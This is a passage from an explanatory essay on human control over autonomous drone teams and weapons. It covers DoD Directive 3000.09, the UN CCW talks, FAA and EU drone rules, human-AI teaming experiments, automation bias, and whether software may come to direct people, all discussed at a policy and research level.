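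Having an operator check each target can save lives overall even if it lets more drones through. Suppose each drone that gets through kills three people, and checking every target while the gun fires lets two more through, killing six. Suppose also that an airliner with 150 people aboard might be nearby, and that the operator would always recognise it. Checking then saves lives overall if the chance that the gun would otherwise shoot the airliner down is more than 6/150, or 4 per cent. The chance is unlikely to be that high at a remote desert base, but it might be near a busy airport. A commander can also reduce the danger in advance by closing the airspace.

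People make such mistakes too. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile crew mistook a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. A human decision is a weaker safeguard when the person has little time and sees only what the machine has classified.

The reply therefore succeeds for the narrow decision of whether to fire at an object that is approaching fast, has nobody aboard and will soon do harm. It does not show that a drone looking for vehicles to attack should choose its targets without a human, because such a drone can usually wait or return to base. Approvals long before an attack are a separate matter. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued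 guidance in November 2026 meant to speed up the buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons. This could bring a gun to the base months sooner, but would not give its operator more time during an attack.

### What control over a group requires

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. With one vehicle, this might mean a person looks at the target and decides. With a large group, nobody can do that for each member, so the person has to control the group's behaviour as a whole. Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) addresses this problem for military swarms.

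In *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020), Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described how people shape an attack at several levels of command, from setting political aims to choosing and checking targets to the strike itself. On this account, the person who presses the button may have less control than the planners who decided what that person would see. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also wrote *Swarm Robotics* (2020), about groups of machines that coordinate among themselves.

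Spreading control across a chain of people has a weakness, because each may assume that somebody else has checked. At least one person has to understand how the whole group will behave where he is sending it. To have meaningful control, that person would need to know:

- what the group counts as a target, and what it tends to mistake for one
- where it can go and for how long
- who or what else is likely to be there
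- how its members pass tasks and approvals to one another
- what they will do if they lose contact

Limits on area and time make it much easier for a commander to know who is within the vehicles' reach. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second for ten minutes can reach anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. No commander can know who is in an area that large. If the software confines the group to a square with sides of 2 kilometres, he only has to know who is in those 4 square kilometres for ten minutes, and he might have another drone watching them.

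Predicting the group's behaviour is harder. If each of 20 drones can be in any of five modes, the group has 5²⁰ possible combinations, or about 95 trillion, and engineers can test only a tiny sample of them. They can make the sample more informative by allowing fewer modes or forbidding dangerous combinations, such as two armed drones acting on the same sighting as if each had confirmed it independently.

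The commander also has to be able to stop the group, or part of it, in time. Suppose a stop order passes from drone to drone, takes half a second at each step and needs eight steps to reach the furthest one. At 20 metres per second, that drone flies 80 metres before it receives the order. Drones that are out of contact will not receive it, so the display should show how many have confirmed it. If 18 of 20 confirm, the commander knows that two may carry on until they reach a time limit loaded before launch.

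A person could meet all of these conditions without approving any targets. If approval requests came faster than he could judge them, he could approve every target and still meet none of the conditions.

### The rules in December 2026

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and was last reissued in January 2023. Governments also discuss such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). US civil drones fly mostly under the FAA's Part 107, and the agency has proposed Part 108 for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The European Union regulates drones under Regulation 2019/947.

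| Rule | Decision it reserves for a person | Does it demand remote input? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | Whether to use force, and within what limits | No, if a person decides before activation |
| Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons | Which targets or groups of targets to attack | Only if the operator has not chosen them before launch |
| Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised weapons | Whether to stop an attack | Yes, the operator must be able to intervene |
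| CCW | None specific to autonomous weapons yet | No |
| Part 107 | How one aircraft flies | Yes, the pilot must be able to direct it |
| Proposed Part 108 | Whether to step in for safety | Yes, when needed, with a plan for lost contact |
| EU drone regulation, autonomous flights | Whether to authorise the operation | No |

### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that when the Pentagon revised the directive, it stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

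An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request more input from the operator. Senior officials must also review most such weapons before development and again before use, which means much of the human judgement happens long before any mission.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposal had met the criteria, or officials had granted waivers.

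The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review, including operator-supervised ones that protect crewed bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. These weapons may select only objects as targets, not people. The exemption is thus consistent with the argument from incoming drones, but it is narrow and requires an operator who can intervene.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses its targets. If the weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with the operator, it may still attack targets the operator had already selected, but it may not choose new ones. The rule therefore does not require the link to stay up.

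These provisions leave the problem of reassigned tasks largely open. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a convoy, so one decision can cover many attacks. The rule on lost contact depends on whether an operator selected the target, not on which vehicle he expected to attack it. A second drone could apparently take over the target even if its sensors were worse. The general duty to exercise appropriate judgement might rule this out, but a commander would have to work out how that duty applies.

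Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The policy may soon change further, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

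Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the directive's categories, which people often confuse. CSIS wants it to go further and treat the whole chain of systems that finds, selects and attacks a target as one weapon. That would suit vehicle teams better. If one drone finds a target, another confirms it and a third fires, a reviewer who assesses each drone separately could miss that no person chose the target. Congress may also act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

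### The UN weapons talks

The CCW's 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Most participating governments wanted binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

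The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". An expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. According to Løvold, an early-morning draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by 3:30.

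The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. For now, the convention does not require a human to approve, supervise or be able to stop an autonomous weapon. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to take precautions.

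Even a binding treaty could leave unclear how human authorisation applies to a group of drones. A rule that a human must authorise "an attack" would mean little until states agreed whether 50 drones striking 50 vehicles make one attack or 50. A single approval for all 50 strikes might amount to no more than permission to launch, but an operator who took 10 seconds to approve each strike separately would need more than eight minutes.

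### One pilot, one aircraft

Part 107 covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). No one may act as the remote pilot of more than one aircraft at a time. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft, and the pilot or an observer must normally be able to see it. The FAA can waive these limits, as it does for drone light shows. If the coast search flew under Part 107, its single operator would need one waiver to fly three drones and another to send one out of sight behind the headland.

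The limit on how many aircraft one pilot may fly at once makes it clear who is responsible for each aircraft. However, it does not depend on how much the software can do. A pilot who steers one drone by hand has a different workload from a pilot who supervises three that fly themselves, but only the second pilot needs a waiver for the number of aircraft.

Part 108 would remove the fixed limit, and the FAA would instead assess proposals to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. In larger or riskier operations, flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and step in if safety required it. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

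The lawyer Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that the proposed rules would bar companies from assigning a flight coordinator more aircraft than he could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. This is a better test than average workload, because a company would have to plan for fog or anything else that makes many drones request help at once. The proposal also limits fleet sizes for some permits, but those limits do not set how many aircraft one person may supervise.

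Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company. This suits a team whose tasks move between vehicles, since the same company is responsible for the outcome whichever drone does the task. The company would have to record each flight's path and the names of its assigned staff. Those records would help investigators trace a collision, but would not by themselves show why the software had given a task to one drone instead of another.

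The proposal does not require constant contact, but operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have procedures for when it is lost. Software would keep drones away from one another and from other aircraft that broadcast their positions, because a flight coordinator usually couldn't react quickly enough.

Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July, and the law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue it, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had reopened public comment in January on which aircraft must give way and how they make themselves visible electronically. The final rule could therefore differ from the proposal. A company that wants one person to fly several small drones still needs a waiver or other special permission.

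### A European contrast

The EU's drone regulation goes further than either US rule in allowing flight without remote input. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Such flights do not qualify for the low-risk "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation. In the "specific" category, for riskier flights, an operator can apply to an aviation authority for permission to fly autonomously. The operator does not have to name a remote pilot, but it must allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight.

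The authority decides before launch, when it has time to ask what happens if a drone loses its position or two drones choose the same route, but nobody may be able to correct a mistake during the flight. The draft ship code discussed earlier instead expected people to be ready to take over at any time. A ship can carry people or dangerous cargo for weeks, so an accident could do more harm and people have more time to step in. A small drone over an empty beach may be safer with a good plan for landing itself than with a pilot who depends on a radio link.

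## Criticisms of human-machine teaming, and the replies

A rule requiring that a person be able to step in does not ensure that the person will decide well. Supporters of human-machine teaming, the design idea that people and machines should work together as one team, think good design can ensure good decisions. They expect the team to do better than either people or machines alone. Critics doubt this, and they disagree about whether people should have less input or more.

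### The centaur argument

The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls human-machine teams "centaurs", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. As Sparrow and Henschke (2023) summarise his argument in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, machines react quickly and take in large amounts of data, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas. A combination should therefore do better than either alone in most military tasks.

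One of Scharre's models is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets, shells and mortar bombs. Radar and computers control it, and it can fire without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) make a similar case to British and American policymakers in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from RUSI and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit. They define teaming as a feedback loop in which the person and the machine each change what the other does. A drone that classifies targets qualifies because its results alter the operator's next decision, but an artillery piece doesn't because it produces no information of its own that the operator can respond to. They advise armed forces to delegate as much as possible to machines and have people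 work at the limits of what machines can do. In the coast search, the operator would then handle the doubtful pictures and the family's phone call.

The guide draws on three workshops, existing literature and talks with experts, so it is a forecast rather than a measurement. Its reasoning also depends on an easily missed condition. Suppose half of the pictures a drone takes are foggy. Its software judges 90 per cent of the clear pictures correctly but only 50 per cent of the foggy ones, while the operator judges 80 per cent of both kinds correctly.

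| Who judges which pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| The drone judges all of them | 70% |
| The operator judges all of them | 80% |
| The drone judges the clear ones and the operator the foggy ones | 85% |
| Each judges a random half | 75% |
| The operator judges the clear ones and the drone the foggy ones | 65% |

An operator and a machine with different strengths can do better together than either would alone, but only if somebody knows which of them should judge each case. If too many cases go to the wrong one, the team can do worse than either would alone. To beat the operator working alone, the system has to send more than three quarters of the pictures to the right judge.

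### Is "team" the wrong word?

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review in a physics journal, criticizes how engineers use the word "team". In research on human groups, a team is two or more people who depend on one another, adapt to one another and have separate roles in pursuing a goal they all value. The drones in the coast search have roles and depend on one another, but they don't value finding the kayaker. If the search fails, he may die and the operator has to live with the failure, while the drones lose nothing. The review calls this exposure to harm "vulnerability" and criticizes engineers for tending to replace it with "risk", which they can express as a probability.

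A human searcher who cares about the result will mention problems that nobody asked about, such as fog that has made his search pointless. A drone reports only what its designers built it to report, so an operator who thinks of it as a teammate may wrongly take its silence as good news. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should instead aim for powerful tools and remotely operated devices, with people clearly responsible for them.

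What people are told about a machine can change how they treat it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports an experiment in which crews of three operated a simulated drone. The pilot was always human, but the researchers told half of the crews that it was a computer. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, liked it more and, in later missions, felt less workload. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an earlier experiment with 56 people, in which participants who were told they depended on a computer came to see themselves and the computer as a team. They also conformed more to its information, which is a drawback if the information is wrong.

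Supporters can reply that teaming doesn't require a machine to care about anything. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) base teaming on interdependence, the relationships people and machines use to manage what each needs from the other in a joint activity. A need is "hard" if the work can't proceed unless it is met, and "soft" if meeting it would only make the work faster or more reliable. For each task, designers ask who could do it and who could help. The table applies a simplified version of this method to the coast search.

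| Task | Can the drone do it alone? | What the operator can add | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a mast | Yes | Nothing in time | None |
| Search an open beach | Yes | A better order of beaches | Soft: saves time |
| Recognise a person in the surf | Not reliably | A check on doubtful pictures | Soft: fewer mistakes |
| Search the beach the family named | Not without the location | The location | Hard |

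A drone could also help the operator, for example by warning him that he has left a request unanswered. But meeting one need often creates another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog sees the way for a blind person, but the person then has to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, when an operator checks doubtful pictures, the search depends on his communications link and his free time.

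To support these relationships, each party's behaviour must be observable, so that others can see its relevant status and what it knows; predictable enough for others to plan around; and directable, so that others can influence it. For a drone in fog, that could mean a display of how far its camera can see, a known battery level at which it turns back, and a command that swaps it for the drone with a heat-sensing camera. The Orlando light show lacked observability, because the crew's indicators were green although nobody had sent the final flight paths. The aim is to supply only the information needed for the relationships the designer has chosen, since too much can be as harmful as too little.

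Johnson and colleagues used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams guided simulated robots through disaster-response tasks, and their team came first. The result can't show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in software, skill and practice.

Coactive design answers the engineering part of the objection, because it gives designers a list of things to build without requiring them to assume that a drone has commitments. The label "teammate" still affects operators, but a designer can avoid this by using the method without telling operators that the drones are their teammates.

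### An AI pilot with a human crew

If teaming works, adding a capable machine to a crew should produce a capable crew. Cooke and colleagues tested this with 30 crews, each flying one simulated drone on five missions of up to 40 minutes. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew it and a photographer took pictures of targets, all communicating by typed messages. In ten crews the pilot was an AI, in ten it was a novice like the other two crew members, and in ten it was an experienced research staff member who asked for and passed on information at the right moments.

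| Average result | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, out of 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The crews with an AI pilot did about as well overall as the all-novice crews, with no statistically significant difference in mission scores, but they were slower to get a good photograph of each target. When the researchers introduced surprises, such as a new target in mid-mission, crews with the expert were far more likely to deal with them than either of the other groups. The AI's crews dealt with fewer than the novices did, but that difference could easily be chance. Since novice humans had similar trouble, the experiment doesn't support the claim that having an AI pilot makes a crew unable to cope when something unusual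 happens.

The AI's crews shared information differently from the others. Their members gave fewer general updates on their status, 14.9 on average compared with 19.3 among novices and 25.5 with the expert, and repeated their requests more often. As the missions went on, people in the all-human crews needed to ask one another about their status less, but this didn't change in the AI's crews. The AI's crews didn't learn to send information before anyone asked for it, as good crews increasingly do.

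When simple software agents played the other two roles, the AI pilot scored 889 over 120 runs, better than the average human pilot, but it scored only 608 with real people. A designer who tests a vehicle team only with a simulated operator could likewise overestimate how well it will work with a real one.

The results may slightly overstate the AI's performance. In four of its 50 missions, the AI stopped responding to its crew, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. Scoring those missions as zero would lower the crews' average by about 23 points, to 270, still above the novices' 249.

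Some of the AI's weaknesses came from the technology of its time. It was a model of human thinking built from about 2,400 rules, and the researchers gave participants sample sentences to follow because it couldn't handle the full range of ordinary English. They warned that it probably wouldn't recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area". A current language model would have no difficulty with that. But a new experiment would have to test whether it would also tell the photographer about a change of height before he needed to know.

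The experiment used one aircraft and gave the AI the role of a colleague, so it did not test how many vehicles a person can supervise or how well vehicles divide tasks among themselves. The finding about communication is easier to apply to groups of vehicles, since an operator with six drones has even less time to request a status update from each one.

### What hundreds of other experiments found

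*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means 2.3 points lower.

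| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that meant choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that meant creating something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

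People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Much depended on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with, and two tasks from one study in the collection suggest why. The last two columns below are calculated by assuming that people and software make mistakes independently, and they cover only the cases where one was right and the other wrong.

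| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together | Disputes settled correctly | If people had always sided with the better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 60% | 69% |

People were good at telling when the software was wrong about birds but not about hotel reviews, where they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on their own opinion.

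The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they excluded studies that had not yet passed peer review, which leaves out some of the newest evidence. Stronger models may not close the gap, because AI alone would outperform people on more tasks, and the shortfall was largest on such tasks in the 2024 analysis.

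The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an exception. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups beat both medical professionals and AI systems because the two make different mistakes that cancel out. These groups pooled several opinions instead of leaving one person to accept or reject the software's answer. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. Three drones running the same recognition software would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a person's vote would help them more than adding a fourth drone's.

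These averages apply most directly to deciding whether a find in the coast search is real. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, as an operator does when he confirms or rejects a drone's sighting. If the software becomes better than he is at recognising people in the water, his checks may lower its accuracy. But accuracy counts a missed person and a false alarm equally. If he rechecks pictures the software rejected, finds the kayaker in one and wrongly sends drones back to ten others, the total number of mistakes rises by nine, but he has probably saved a life.

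These criticisms apply much less to decisions about where the drones should search. In OPS-USERS and in Robinson and colleagues' field test, operators helped by adding tasks that the vehicles had not generated, rather than by second-guessing the software's answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results in experiments that divided the work, but the researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. Both analyses also leave out jobs that a person or machine can't do alone, which include much of the work teams of drones are meant to do.

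### Supervision that gets worse with use

An operator who starts out better than the software may lose that advantage. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators have to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation, but automation gives them less practice. If the computer decides faster than they can, or weighs more factors, they can't check its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

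Automation may erode pilots' thinking skills more than their manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well after years of using automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, steering a drone by hand for an hour a month would not keep an operator good at judging where six drones should be.

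Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a usually reliable machine over other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed, they did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that it didn't point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it.

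Approval can then become a habit. Suppose an operator receives 300 proposals an hour, of which three are bad. He has 12 seconds for each, and if he approves everything without reading it, he will be right 99 per cent of the time but contribute nothing. People who do check also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

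The usual reply is to send the operator fewer but more important decisions. Suppose a software filter passes on only the 30 most doubtful of those 300 proposals. The operator then has two minutes for each, and if all three bad ones are among them, one in ten is bad. On the luggage figures, he would catch 84 per cent of the bad proposals he sees, up from 70 per cent. But he never sees the bad proposals that the filter fails to pass on. The change therefore helps only if the filter passes on more than 70/84, or about 83 per cent, of the bad proposals, which it will not do if it misses the same kinds of error as the planner.

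Evidence for other remedies is mixed:

- **Explanations.** Many designers show the reasons for a recommendation, or how confident the software is. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of either in 2024. In 2026, explanations went with larger improvements over people working alone, but this too was an exploratory result.
- **Deciding first.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by giving their own answer before seeing its suggestion. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least.
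- **A chance to undo.** Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses of rare items in such searches came from answering too fast. When people could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. A short delay before a drone acts would give an operator the same chance.
- **Planted errors.** Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A drone team's software could plant bad proposals in the same way, provided that it blocked any the operator approved by mistake.

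All four tests come from other kinds of work, and the main experiments on vehicle teams can't make up for this because their missions lasted ten to thirty minutes. They measured fresh, attentive operators, and the case for keeping a person in the loop may look weaker in the fifth hour of an uneventful shift.

### When the machine directs the person

Sparrow and Henschke think the centaur has its parts the wrong way round. They expect many military teams to be "minotaurs", with a bull's head on a man's body, in which AI directs and people carry out the physical work. Their argument runs as follows:

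1. AI has advanced faster at mental tasks, such as identifying targets and planning routes, than robots have at physical ones, such as loading guns, crossing mud or clearing a building.
2. Armed forces will therefore find it easier to replace the people who direct than the people who lift and carry.
3. As fighting speeds up, people have less time to decide, so commanders hand more decisions to software.
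4. Soldiers learn to trust software that is usually right, and its advice gradually acquires the force of an order.
5. Once the software is good enough, a soldier who overrides it endangers everyone around him, so following it becomes a moral duty as well as a habit.
6. Forces that work this way will beat centaurs, which puts pressure on everyone else to copy them.

Critics point to civilian life, where software already determines what Amazon's warehouse workers fetch and from where, and which routes lorry drivers take. They also suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's own example, is really a minotaur, a team in which the machine directs the human, because the person who authorises its shots is unlikely to overrule it.

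The argument is weakest for the vehicle teams themselves, because it assumes that machines are clumsy in the physical world, and Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that flying avoids most of those difficulties. Software that controls drones can search a coast without using human bodies. The people it is most likely to direct are those who work around the vehicles. At DARPA's swarm exercise, staff changed batteries and revived disabled aircraft, and software could easily have told them which aircraft to attend to next. Software could also direct an operator who spends his day responding to pictures in queue order, able to veto each one but with no say in what the team is doing.

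Time pressure, the third step, is real in defence against incoming drones but hardly applies to choosing which beach to search next.

The fifth step goes too far, because software that is better on average isn't better in every case. Suppose that when the software labels a vehicle hostile, it is right 95 per cent of the time, or odds of 19 to 1. A soldier then sees a red cross on the vehicle's roof. If one in 1,000 hostile vehicles carries such a mark, but half of those wrongly labelled hostile do, the sighting is 500 times more likely if the software is wrong. The odds that the vehicle is hostile fall to 19 to 500, or about 4 per cent, and he should hold fire. This holds only if the software had not already taken the red cross into account. If it has all the information he has and weighs it better, Sparrow and Henschke are right that he should usually defer. The value of his judgement depends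 on whether he has information the machine lacks, as the operator did in the example of the weakened building after an earthquake.

Sparrow and Henschke consider moral objections to letting machines command people. One, drawn from Kant, is that a machine can't respect the people it sends into danger and so uses them merely as tools. Another is that its power over them is arbitrary, since it can't take part in giving and answering reasons. Both objections also apply to a human general who sends troops to their deaths out of military necessity, so Sparrow and Henschke doubt that either settles the matter. They still sense something wrong in giving machines that authority. They also note that anyone who would forbid machines from giving people orders would find it hard to justify letting machines kill people.

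Critics who contrast "centaur" teams, in which a human directs machines, with "minotaur" teams, in which an AI directs humans, concede that the contrast is overdrawn. A squad that takes its goals from an AI may itself answer to a human officer, so its classification depends on who is counted as part of the team. Designers would do better to check, for each decision, whether the person has the time, information and authority to refuse. A record of refusals is not enough by itself. If operators of the C-RAM air-defence system went a year without refusing a shot, the system could have made no mistakes, or the operators could have stopped really checking. Testing them with simulated friendly aircraft that the system wrongly marks as targets would help to show which.

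### The same evidence, used both ways

Most of these findings appear in arguments for less human input and in arguments for more.

| Finding | Argument for less human input | Argument for more |
|---|---|---|
| People approve proposals without checking them | Drop approvals that add nothing but delay | Slow the system down and train operators until their approval means something |
| Combinations do worse when the AI is better alone | Let the AI decide by itself | Change the person's task to one where people are better |
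| Machines have nothing at stake | Treat them as tools and let them run, since they are not colleagues | Reserve judgement for people, who have something to lose |
| AI takes over the directing role | Accept it where it wins battles and saves lives | Restrict it by treaty or doctrine |

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* agrees with the right-hand column on what machines have at stake. Sparrow and Henschke list the steps a society would need to take to keep people in command, including considering a legal ban, but are unsure whether it should take them. Vaccaro and colleagues fit neither column, because they reject the conclusion that combining people with AI is a bad idea and want researchers to look for better ways to divide the work. Supporters of teaming are also divided. Kaushal and colleagues distinguish it from full autonomy but also call it a possible stepping stone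 towards greater autonomy.

To choose between the columns for a particular decision, researchers would have to compare the software alone, the software with the present form of human input, and the software with an improved form. If the improved version still performs worse than the software alone, the case for removing the person is strong, judged by results. Few experiments include even the first of these comparisons. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis came with a measurement of the AI's performance alone.
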